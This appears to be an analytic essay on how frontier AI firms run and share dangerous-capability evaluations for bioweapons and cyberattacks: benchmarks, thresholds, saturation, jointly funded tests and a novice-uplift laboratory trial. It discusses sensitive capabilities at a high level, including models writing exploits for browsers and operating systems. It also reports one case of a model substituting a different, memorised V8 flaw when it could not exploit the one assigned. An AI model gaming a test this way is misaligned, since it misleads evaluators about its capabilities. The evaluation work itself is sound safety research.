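| Amazon | Someone who isn't a subject expert | Other public research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Online resources of 2023 |
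| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | Not stated |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Other tools currently available |
| Microsoft | Low-skilled people, at its "critical" level | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background | Tools of 2021 |

Some of this wording is now out of date. For example, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in 2026, as the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) shows.

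A common threshold leads to similar tests. If every firm asks whether its model could help a novice make a known pathogen, every firm has to work out what usually stops novices. OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles is laboratory skill, especially the practical knowledge needed when an experiment fails. Troubleshooting questions are the natural way to test this, and in spring 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used the virology test and at least part of LAB-Bench. Each framework concerns the firm's own models, so each firm has to run its tests itself.

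The firms probably made those choices because they had similar worries and looked to the same few specialists for tests. The brief can't have caused the choices, at least not at OpenAI, which published the o3 report in April. The Forum was recording thresholds that the firms had already adopted.

The thresholds also differ just enough to make results hard to reuse. The Forum admits that "significant" help has no agreed definition, and the baselines for measuring it vary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of novices succeed at a task with a model. Without it, 12 percent would succeed using the tools of 2021, 18 percent using the online resources of 2023 and 30 percent using everything available today. The uplift is 28, 22 or 10 percentage points, depending on the baseline. A firm that acts at 20 points would act under the first two baselines but not the third.

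With an up-to-date baseline, a model may never seem to add much, even while the total danger from all available tools keeps growing. A baseline fixed at a particular year avoids this problem, but it becomes less realistic over time, and it's hard to run a trial in which people can't use any software from the last five years. Until the firms agree on a baseline, one firm could accept another's raw success rates but not necessarily its conclusion.

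### The case for repeating tests

Repeating the virology test, for example, was useful. When OpenAI ran it on o3 and its predecessor o1, both scored 59 percent, so the newer model seemed no better at solving laboratory problems. SecureBio later tested the same two models in the harder format, and Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

The easier format had probably stopped distinguishing between strong models. The 9-point gap is also unlikely to be due to chance. If SecureBio used 322 questions, as in the version OpenAI now runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is roughly 1 to 17 points. SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI wasn't ignoring advice. But anyone who relied on OpenAI's result would have missed a real improvement in a worrying ability.

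Different tests of the same ability can also give conflicting results. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench both test whether a model can work out what went wrong in an experiment, and OpenAI sets both thresholds at the 80th percentile of expert performance. Astra scores below the threshold on ProtocolQA even if every refusal counts as a success (45 percent against 54), but above it on TroubleshootingBench without any adjustment (48 percent against 36). The tests use different questions and different small panels of experts, 19 people for one and 12 for the other. Relying on either test alone could easily have led a firm to the wrong conclusion.

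These are good arguments for repeating tests, but they don't quite justify what the firms are doing, because each firm tests its own model. SecureBio caught the problem with o3 by testing the same model again. When Anthropic runs a troubleshooting test on Claude, it learns almost nothing about whether OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra correctly. Six firms testing six models might discover flaws in a shared test, or find that two tests rank models differently, but only if they compare results. Otherwise, apart from any outside testing, each model's results still depend on one firm's tests and any mistakes that firm makes.

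A firm also does not need to build the second test itself. In the earlier example, separate testing cost 264 units and sharing one version of each test cost 64. If the six firms instead shared two independently built versions of each of the four tests, and every firm ran both, building would cost 2 × 4 × 10 = 80 units and running would cost 6 × 8 × 1 = 48, for a total of 128. Each model would then face two different tests of every ability for less than half the cost of separate testing. The saving would be smaller if sharing made the questions more likely to leak, because the firms would have to replace them more often.

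## Which cyber tests the member firms report

In its February 2026 report, the Frontier Model Forum listed nine public benchmarks that its members had cited when reporting on cyber risk.

| Benchmark | Year | Members citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Meta |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2024 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| CTIBench | 2024 | Amazon |
| CyberMetric | 2024 | Amazon |
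| SECURE | 2024 | Amazon |
| SecBench | 2024 | Microsoft |
| CVE-Bench | 2025 | OpenAI |
| CyberGym | 2025 | Anthropic |
| CyberSecEval 4 | 2025 | Meta |

Each of the last seven benchmarks was cited by only one member. Anthropic and OpenAI cited four benchmarks between them and shared one, an overlap of 0.25. Amazon and Meta shared one of five, an overlap of 0.20. Of the 15 possible pairs among the six firms, nine had no benchmark in common.

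The overlap of 0.25 between Anthropic and OpenAI overstates how much cyber testing they had in common, because the benchmark they shared was SWE-bench Verified, which tests general software work. Without it, their overlap is zero, Google DeepMind has no benchmark on the list, and Cybench is the only test any two members had in common.

SWE-bench Verified is also the only test in the table that one member released and its competitors used. OpenAI published it for anyone to use, so Anthropic and Google didn't need an arrangement with OpenAI to run it.

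The list leaves out private tests, and the Forum calls it non-comprehensive, so Google DeepMind may have run more than the one test listed for it.

### The same skills under different names

The Forum's appendix is longer, with 44 entries (CyberGym appears twice). Eleven of the entries are documents listed under a member's name. Many of these documents combine several methods, so the rows below can add up to more than the number of documents.

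| Firm | Documents | CTF | Range | Knowledge benchmark | Capability benchmark | Safeguard evaluation | Red-teaming | Controlled trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

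Ten of the 11 documents involve CTF puzzles, a common test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Among the public benchmarks, CVE-Bench, cited by OpenAI, has agents exploit flaws in web applications, and CyberGym, cited by Anthropic, has them reproduce flaws in real software. Apart from SWE-bench Verified, the two firms cited three different benchmarks, but all three mainly test the ability to find and exploit flaws. Amazon and Microsoft also had no benchmark in common, but the Forum classes both CyberMetric and SecBench as tests of security knowledge.

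So the firms' testing was less specialised than a list of benchmark names suggests, even allowing for how broad the skill is.

The firms differ most clearly in controlled trials. The only ones in the appendix come from two Meta documents of 2024, the Llama 3 paper and CyberSecEval 3, which may well describe the same trial. The Forum doesn't report that other firms relied on Meta's work, which would have made this a division of labour. A 2024 trial of Llama 3 would also be poor evidence about a competitor's model in 2026.

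The appendix also undercounts Amazon's tests of Nova 2.0 Lite. It lists puzzles and two kinds of benchmark, but Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, also describe tests on Hack The Box, a platform of practice machines and networks. The model first worked alone. Where it failed, the testers gave it extra context, and in a last phase it assisted a person. Krishna and colleagues found only a marginal improvement over a human baseline, in cloud security. The comparison resembles a controlled trial, but they don't say how many people took part or how they measured the baseline.

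A separate agent tried to write malware that could get past modern defences. Amazon's team also lists social engineering among the abilities it assessed, but reports no result for it.

### What the thresholds require

The Frontier Model Forum also tabulated its members' cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026. This section sorts them by the two concerns the Forum sees as common to most of them.

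| Firm | Help for people | Attacks by the model itself | Mentions finding new flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking | Automates building and using exploits | Yes |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhances destructive attacks, whoever the attacker is | Automates such attacks | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | Not mentioned | No |
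| Meta | Not mentioned | Breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish | Yes |
| Microsoft | Attackers of low to medium skill, and experts at the top level | Partly automates simple tasks, at a lower level | Yes |
| OpenAI | Not mentioned | Attacks hardened targets from start to finish | Yes |

The firms agree a little less than the Forum suggests. Meta and OpenAI define their thresholds mostly by what a model can automate, while Microsoft focuses more on whom it helps. Meta has a third threshold, for large-scale fraud and scams, and Microsoft's "medium" level includes helping low-skilled attackers with phishing and social engineering. Meta and Microsoft therefore have a reason to test whether a model can deceive people. The other four firms' thresholds don't mention deception. The firms agree most closely on new flaws, which five of the six mention.

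As in biology, similar thresholds lead to similar tests. A firm worried about AI carrying out attacks without human help needs to test agents in cyber ranges or against real systems. If it is also worried about AI finding new flaws, it needs targets whose flaws nobody has listed in advance. Five firms therefore have a reason to build or obtain much the same difficult test.

There are hardly any trials with human participants, although a threshold based on how much a model helps people should lead to them. One explanation is that a model able to complete an attack can presumably do so for a novice who asks, so a firm that sees its agent succeed wouldn't learn much more from a trial. Trials are more useful for a model that can help with an attack but can't complete one. Amazon found that Nova 2.0 Lite roughly fits this description.

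The differences in wording also affect whether one firm could use another's test. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention. To check this, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts could supervise for safety and confirm results, but not suggest ideas. Astra built working exploits for both targets. Amazon's threshold concerns what a moderately skilled person could do with the model, so its test would need a person directing the work. Amazon could reuse OpenAI's targets, but not the rest of the test.

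### Google DeepMind's own scheme

The Forum's taxonomy cannot have caused the differences in its tables, because every benchmark dates from 2024 or 2025 and the Forum compiled the tables from documents the firms had already written. Amazon was using its general approach by July 2025, when Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) combined benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*. The firms could have influenced one another in the discussions that led to the taxonomy, but nothing in the tables shows that any firm agreed to test a particular skill.

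Google DeepMind had gone furthest in building its own scheme. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, complained that existing tests were ad hoc and didn't cover all the phases of an attack. They started from the cyberattack chain, a standard model in computer security with seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target
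2. Weaponisation, or preparing the malicious program
3. Delivery, for example by email
4. Exploitation of a flaw
5. Installation of lasting access
6. Command and control, or directing the compromised machine remotely
7. Actions on objectives, such as stealing data

They then studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued, and chose seven typical patterns of attack. For each stage of a pattern, they considered how much time, effort and knowledge an attacker needs, and what stops the attacker from working at a larger scale. Google would track how far AI lowers these barriers across a set of attacks, which they compare to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

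Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work, including 60 to find a flaw and 5 to write a convincing email (invented figures). A model that halves the time needed to find the flaw saves 30 hours, while one that writes the email instantly saves 5. A firm that wants to know how much AI changes this attack should therefore spend more of its testing budget on how well models find flaws. The priority would be different for an attack that depends mainly on deceiving people.

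Google worked with outside organisations to build 50 new challenges along the attack chain, none based on public puzzles. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of them but none of the 12 hardest, so the set was far from saturated.

Rodriguez and colleagues also concluded that testers had paid too little attention to evasion and persistence (avoiding detection and keeping access). They made operational security a separate area in their challenges. The Forum's taxonomy, published eleven months later, puts staying hidden under network operations, so a firm could report tests of network operations without testing whether a model can stay hidden.

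There is no sign that another member uses Google's challenges. The Forum lists the framework only as a Google document, and the 50 challenges don't appear among the cyber tests that Amazon reported in January 2026, Anthropic in June and July, or OpenAI in September. Google published its method, so a competitor could have built a similar set without saying so. To use the actual challenges, a competitor would need Google to share them, and Google may have preferred to keep them private to avoid contamination.

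The Forum seems to have used Google's vocabulary. Rodriguez and colleagues sort tests into CTF-style exercises, knowledge benchmarks, uplift studies, cyber range exercises and forecasting studies. The Forum's taxonomy includes all of these categories except forecasting studies, and both documents describe a range as "more elaborate" than an individual CTF. In this case, the shared terms probably went from a member to the Forum, so a later Google document that used them wouldn't be evidence that the taxonomy had spread.

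### Anthropic's and OpenAI's saturated tests

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, which predates the taxonomy, covered Cybench and a suite of challenges in areas such as web security, cryptography and networks. According to *Section 3*, a digest of the later card for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.5 solved 89 percent of the Cybench tasks. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved 100 percent, and Anthropic decided that the benchmark no longer told it enough about its strongest models. (Meserole told Congress that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task. The digest gives Opus 4.6 the same perfect score, and Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks.)

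By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, CyberGym and Firefox 147 for Claude Sonnet 5. In July, it reported five tests for Claude Opus 5, dropping CyberGym and adding CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym.

OpenAI made a bigger change in September, when it retired its internal CTF puzzles and CVE-Bench for GPT-6 Astra because they were saturated. It also dropped VulnLMP, another test from its earlier cards, in favour of newer benchmarks and expert assessments.

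| Test | Where it comes from | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Public | Yes | Yes |
| ExploitGym | Public | Yes | Yes |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Yes | Yes |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Public | – | Yes |
| SRE-Bench | Public | – | Yes |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | – | Yes |
| Atomic Challenges | Irregular | – | Yes |
| ExploitBench, with recent flaws | Adapted by OpenAI | – | Yes |
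| Sandbox Bench | OpenAI | – | Yes |
| OSS-Fuzz test | Anthropic | Yes | – |
| Firefox 147 | Probably Anthropic | Yes | – |

The table leaves out OpenAI's expert-led attacks and the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges. The institute has tested both firms' models on these ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Anthropic and OpenAI now share three of these 11 tests, an overlap of 0.27. Their overlap in the Forum's table was 0.25, but that table covered only public benchmarks. Among public benchmarks alone, the two firms now share two of four, so their overlap has risen from 0.25 to 0.50. If SWE-bench Verified doesn't count as a cyber test, the rise is from zero to 0.50.

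So these two firms share more tests than they did before the taxonomy. All three shared tests came from outside the Forum's member firms, and neither firm reports a test that the other built. The same was true of the biological benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used in spring 2025.

Saturation is a simpler explanation for this than the taxonomy. The older tests had stopped distinguishing between strong models, so firms had good reason to switch whether or not they had read the Forum's report, and there were few hard public tests to choose from. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* names ExploitBench and ExploitGym as new benchmarks that weren't saturated. Scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview, which hid how much better Mythos was at developing exploits.

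### Private tests of the same skill

Anthropic and OpenAI still build private tests, which overlap in the skills they measure but use different targets. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi describes Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test as measuring whether a model can discover and exploit flaws without guidance, and SecurityWeek also identifies the test as Anthropic's own. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has a model find and exploit flaws in three kinds of software, including programs that read files.

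They have also concentrated on browsers. ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. ExploitGym includes another 181 challenges on V8, and SEC-Bench Pro covers V8 and SpiderMonkey, the engine in Firefox. OpenAI's experts chose a browser as one of their two targets, and Anthropic's Firefox 147 test is named after a version of that browser. Browsers are sensible targets because many people use them and their makers defend them well. But with this many browser tests between them, one of the two firms could probably have worked on something else.

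A firm looking for unclaimed work could have chosen evasion, which Google had publicly identified as neglected in 2025. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra averaged 100 percent on the Atomic Challenges in network attack simulation and in vulnerability research and exploitation, but 52 percent in evasion, where its predecessor averaged 51 percent. None of the 11 tests seems to focus on deceiving people either.

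Some private tests would be hard to share. All but one of the 22 flaws in Sandbox Bench were not publicly known, and OpenAI is withholding the names of the affected programs while it reports the flaws to the developers. OpenAI also modelled the targets on software in its own systems. Sharing the test with five competitors would give them usable leads on flaws in unpatched software, some of it similar to what OpenAI runs.

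OpenAI found that SEC-Bench Pro's public grader was bad at identifying which flaw had caused a crash, so it built a better one and reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer. If the maintainer adopts it, every firm that runs the test will benefit. This work did not involve an agreement among the firms to divide the testing.

### How long a new test lasts

ExploitBench saturated within months of Anthropic's June report. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 percent on it, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. Astra also solved 99.2 percent of SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, with four attempts at each task. Two of the four public benchmarks OpenAI had newly adopted were therefore nearly useless for testing its next flagship model as soon as it announced them.

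The ExploitBench score probably overstates what Astra can do with a flaw it hasn't seen before. The benchmark awards up to 16 flags for each flaw, starting with reaching the faulty code and ending with running arbitrary code. A model that earns 8 flags gets 50 percent, but one that runs arbitrary code gets full credit. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different V8 flaw and used that instead.

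OpenAI made a new version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate was 31.5 percent, compared with 100 percent on the earlier version. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the lower one seems to count only complete exploits, but a firm that saw only the 100 percent figure would have missed the effect of memorization.

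A test that saturates for one model can remain useful for another. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two of OpenAI's less capable models, scored 81.7 and 43.4 percent on the original ExploitBench. Cybench was no longer useful to Anthropic by April, but in January Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite was still improving mainly on the easiest Cybench tasks. Amazon's scores on knowledge tests were closer to the maximum, at above 85 percent on CyberMetric and part of SECURE. A firm with a very strong model could give its retired private tests to a firm with a weaker one and lose almost nothing. OpenAI's internal puzzles might suit Amazon well, but OpenAI doesn't mention offering them to anyone.

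Rapid saturation also strengthens the case for sharing new tests. In the earlier example, a test costs 10 units to build and 1 unit to run on each model. Suppose it saturates after each firm has tested two models.

built alone: (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6 units per result

shared by six firms: (10 + 12) ÷ 12 ≈ 1.8 units per result

If the test lasted for ten models per firm, the figures would be 2 and about 1.2, so sharing would save much less per result. The calculation assumes that a shared test lasts as long as a private one.

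Results from the same test may not be comparable either. Anthropic limits how long a model can work on ExploitGym, and thezvi notes that Opus 5 kept up with Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind with a six-hour one. OpenAI limits the number of tokens instead, which would favor models that write little over those that work fast. The firms could fix this by agreeing on the same limits, which would take much less work than building a test.

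### Too early to see much effect

Amazon's report came out in January 2026, the month before the taxonomy, so it can't reflect any effect of the taxonomy. Anthropic's July card came out about five months after the taxonomy, and OpenAI's September card came out less than seven months after it. The Forum's record of Google, Meta and Microsoft ends with the February taxonomy report.

Firms can replace some tests within that time. OpenAI's refreshed version of ExploitBench includes flaws from as late as August, and the firm published results on 3 September. But adding new flaws to an existing test is much easier than designing one. Irregular needed six months to build FrontierCyber, and six firms dividing up such work would first have to agree on who builds each test and how to protect it. Even if they had started the day the taxonomy came out, few of their tests would have been ready for these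 system cards.

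## Tests and trials paid for jointly or covering several firms' models

Firms that can't agree on who should build a test can pay an outsider to build it, which is roughly how the AI Safety Fund works. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the fund's $12 million came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from the philanthropic donors Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum later, aren't listed as donors.

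### Two rounds of grants

The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients for biological safety tests, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to detect deceptive behaviour in AI. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was winding down, and the Forum began managing the fund. The second round, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, raising the average grant from about $330,000 to about $470,000.

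The *AISF Biosecurity RFP*, a call for proposals issued while Meridian managed the AI Safety Fund, said the fund was independent of its funders and would not exclude their critics. That independence is harder to judge now because some of the firms that gave the money also fund the Forum.

A fund could use a taxonomy to find gaps in testing and pay people to fill them. The second round can't have started from the published taxonomies, because its biosecurity and cybersecurity calls were open by 5 December 2024, as a University of California, Santa Cruz listing shows (*open call meridian institute ai safety fund awards*, 2024). That was 15 days before the biological taxonomy came out and more than a year before the cyber one. The Forum presumably had a draft of the biological taxonomy by then, but Meridian was still running the fund.

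The topics don't follow the taxonomy closely either. Tel Aviv University's *RFP* lists six example topics from the biosecurity call. Tests of a model as a research assistant fit under scientific reasoning, and tests of help with acquiring pathogens match one of the six steps of hazardous knowledge. But the call also covered biological design tools, which the taxonomy largely left out. Two others, removing hazardous information from a model and making open models harder to tamper with, concern safeguards rather than tests. The sixth, "Evasion and obfuscation", is hard to place from its title.

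The choice among proposals came later, so the taxonomy could still have influenced it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names the 11 winners from more than 100 proposals. Seven of the projects concern biology or cybersecurity, and their titles suggest categories for most of them.

| Grantee | Project | Likely method | Likely subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design | Benchmark | Scientific reasoning |
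| Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biosecurity | Red-team exercise | Hazardous biological knowledge |
| SecureBio | Agents' ability to carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm | Benchmark | Automated processes |
| California Institute of Technology | Detecting proteins that mimic biological threats | Not a test of a model | – |
| Morgan State University | People's performance in cyber operations with and without AI | Controlled trial | Cyber operations |
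| Nemesys Insights | ICS benchmark and human uplift study | Benchmark and controlled trial | Probably industrial control systems |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cyber risks of agents that can operate a computer | Capability benchmark | Cyber operations |

The Forum says the proposals went through a rigorous review but doesn't mention the taxonomy, so it's unclear whether the taxonomy influenced which projects were funded. The three biological tests cover three different domains, which seems sensible. SecureBio's project also addresses automated processes, where only Anthropic had reported a benchmark in the three-firm comparison from spring 2025. However, agents were improving quickly, so a reviewer who had never seen the taxonomy would have had a good reason to fund that project.

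The cyber grants address a clearer gap. Meta was the only member with controlled trials in the Forum's list of published cyber evaluations, and two of the three funded cyber projects study how much AI helps people. The Forum awarded these grants about three months before it published the cyber taxonomy, so its decision to fund human trials didn't depend on the finished taxonomy.

The donors split the cost of testing through the fund, but no firm takes on a particular part of the work. Splitting the cost can save as much as sharing a test if all the donors use what they paid for. If six firms each commissioned a separate test at the average second-round price, they would spend about $2.8 million in total, instead of $470,000 for one.

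### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test with money from the fund. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, with original photographs and microscope images. xAI, a developer outside the Forum, says in its framework that the questions come from dozens of expert virologists (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The Forum describes the test as expert-validated.

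Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe lists of 4 to 10 statements for tests in the harder format, in which every choice must be right. Someone who guessed true or false for each statement would get the whole answer right with this probability:

4 statements: (1/2)⁴ ≈ 6.3 percent

10 statements: (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1 percent

A low score on the test isn't necessarily a poor result, because the experts who provided the human baseline scored 22.2 percent. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, hadn't seen it before, and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. The leading model in the test's original paper outperformed 94 percent of the virologists, even in their own specialities. That is worrying, but the experts were working alone with little time, while a virologist with a failed experiment could spend a day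 on it and ask a colleague.

At least three members, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have reported scores on the test, and all three are donors to the fund. An outsider built the test, as with the other tests these firms share, but its users had helped pay for this one. That makes it the best example of a shared test in either field. No member built it for the others, so it doesn't show that members divided the design work. Firms could also use it without joining the Forum, as xAI, which is not a member, lists it among its benchmarks.

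The taxonomy almost certainly didn't lead to the grant. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, dated June 2025, said SecureBio had completed the test earlier that year. The second-round awards came only in November, so the grant must belong to the first round, which the fund announced in April 2024. The test could instead have influenced the taxonomy, which puts the know-how for rescuing a failed experiment under hazardous knowledge. But the Forum doesn't make that connection in its account of either project.

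*BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how models refuse dangerous biological requests, reports that most frontier firms now run proprietary biosecurity evaluations. The Virology Capabilities Test seems to have given several firms a common measurement in addition to their private ones.

### A benchmark with no reported users among the members

The fund also paid Nemesys Insights to develop the bacterial biothreat benchmark mentioned earlier, which breaks an attack down in detail. The finished set has about 1,000 prompts.

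Ackerman and colleagues distinguish a query, which is something an attacker needs to know, from a prompt, which is the exact wording given to a model. They planned to have people write prompts from the queries, with rewards for good ones, and to borrow suitable prompts from older benchmarks. They also planned to collect prompts from a simulation in which participants with different levels of skill played attackers and asked a model for help.

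The researchers would then try to answer each prompt with ordinary search tools and keep only the prompts that were hard to answer that way. This is an inexpensive way to make a benchmark reflect uplift, because a model that answers a remaining prompt accurately and in detail has provided something a search probably wouldn't. But the web changes. A prompt that passed the check in 2025 might have an easy answer online in 2027, and the benchmark would then overstate what a model adds.

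The taxonomy probably didn't prompt the project, even though the designers quoted its definition of a benchmark. The Forum reported this benchmark and the virology test complete at the same time, so this benchmark's grant was probably as early as the virology test's.

Few developers or researchers seem to have adopted the benchmark. OpenAI's September 2026 list of outside contributors to its biological tests doesn't include Nemesys Insights, and the accounts of Anthropic's 2026 tests don't mention the benchmark. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a study of AI systems that do biological research, calls the framework an important step towards realistic threat scenarios but criticises it for lacking a scale for how serious a request is. For its own comparison, the study uses the older Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark because that is the most standard.

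Late release may be part of the explanation. In June 2025 the dataset was still waiting for a review of whether it was safe to publish, and *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), which describes how to use it, did not appear until December. The firms had other tests by then. A firm could also be using the dataset privately, but on the public evidence none of the six has reported a score on it, even though four members helped to fund it and it was meant to be shared.

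### The Active Site trial

The closest the Forum came to a joint study was a laboratory trial run by Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

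Participants attempted five harmless tasks related to making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. Participants had to find their own instructions and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who checked the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

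Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) without it. So few successes give little evidence of whether AI helped. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Active Site also gives the success rates for each task.

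| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants, although the difference for growing cells came close. People with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks. In an analysis chosen after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

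The trial was too small for its main question because the tasks proved harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The actual rate without AI was 6.6 percent, which left them only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, equivalent to a success rate of about 12 percent. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

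### What the Forum and the firms contributed

The Forum, the non-profit Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation paid for the trial. Since the members fund the Forum, all six firms contributed at least indirectly. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it.

The advisory board did have one important power: it authorised publication. In June 2025 the Forum had promised that an "independent advisory board" would review the results before release. The board's ten members included Chris Meserole, the Forum's own executive director. His one seat didn't give the Forum control, and the board allowed publication of a result that many experts hadn't expected. Still, the board wasn't fully independent, because two funders sat on it.

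Hong and colleagues thank 15 people from the six member firms, including four from Anthropic and one each from Amazon and Meta, for help with design and operations. They don't credit any individual firm with providing money or free access to models. The models ran without safety classifiers, which ordinary users can't normally switch off, so the models' three developers probably helped switch them off.

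This study was joint in a fairly strong sense, because the firms' association helped pay for it and the firms' staff helped set it up. But an outside non-profit did the work, so the firms again shared a cost rather than dividing tasks among themselves.

There is little sign that the taxonomy led to the trial. Hong and colleagues cite the Forum's May 2025 brief on biological thresholds but not the taxonomy. The trial more closely matches the Forum's April 2025 suggestion to run expensive tests periodically and apply the results to representative models. It began about two months after that suggestion, so the Forum may well have been planning it already.

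### One trial instead of three

How much firms save by running a joint trial depends on how much each wants to know about its own model. Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 75 people in each group, and each person could spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory.

| Design | Groups | Participants | Laboratory hours | What a firm learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate trials | 6 | 450 | 70,200 | How much its own model helps |
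| One trial with a group for each firm | 4 | 300 | 46,800 | How much its own model helps |
| One trial with all the models together | 2 | 150 | 23,400 | How much access to all three firms' models helps |

Active Site used the cheapest design. Participants could switch between models or use several at once, so the result can't be attributed to any one firm's model. OpenAI's models produced 42 percent of the text, Google's 33 percent and Anthropic's 26 percent, but those shares show only which models people used most. If one firm's model had been very helpful and another's misleading, the combined result could have hidden both. The middle design would have avoided this and still needed a third fewer participants than separate trials, because all three firms would have shared one internet-only group.

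Besides saving money, pooled testing can measure the danger from an attacker who uses several firms' models, which no firm can measure by testing only its own.

The result also goes out of date quickly. Participants got GPT-5 on the 28th day of the study and Claude Opus 4.1 on the 35th, so the models changed during the trial. The paper came out on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Active Site calls the trial a snapshot and wants to repeat it regularly. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because users may get better at working with AI.

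A firm with a new model could reuse the protocol and perhaps the internet-only results. It would then need to recruit only 75 new people, half as many as a full trial. But people would no longer be randomly assigned to the two groups being compared, and those recruited in 2027 might differ from those recruited in 2025 in ways unrelated to the model.

A developer that tests alone may run a much weaker trial. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the developer of a model called Beam ran before release. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The developer admits that the result wasn't statistically significant and that one participant was an outlier, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion doesn't follow, because two models that both helped a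 lot would also show no difference, and a sample this small can't rule out much. A control group with only internet access, shared among several developers, would have been more useful than another private trial.

### A computer-based study with the opposite result

In a study also published in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that AI helped novices a great deal. Their 57 participants answered questions and completed computer tasks from eight benchmarks, and had up to 13 hours for the longest.

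| | Active Site trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Laboratory tasks | Questions, coding and design tasks |
| AI models | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | The same three firms, and others |
| Result without AI | 6.6% completed the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |
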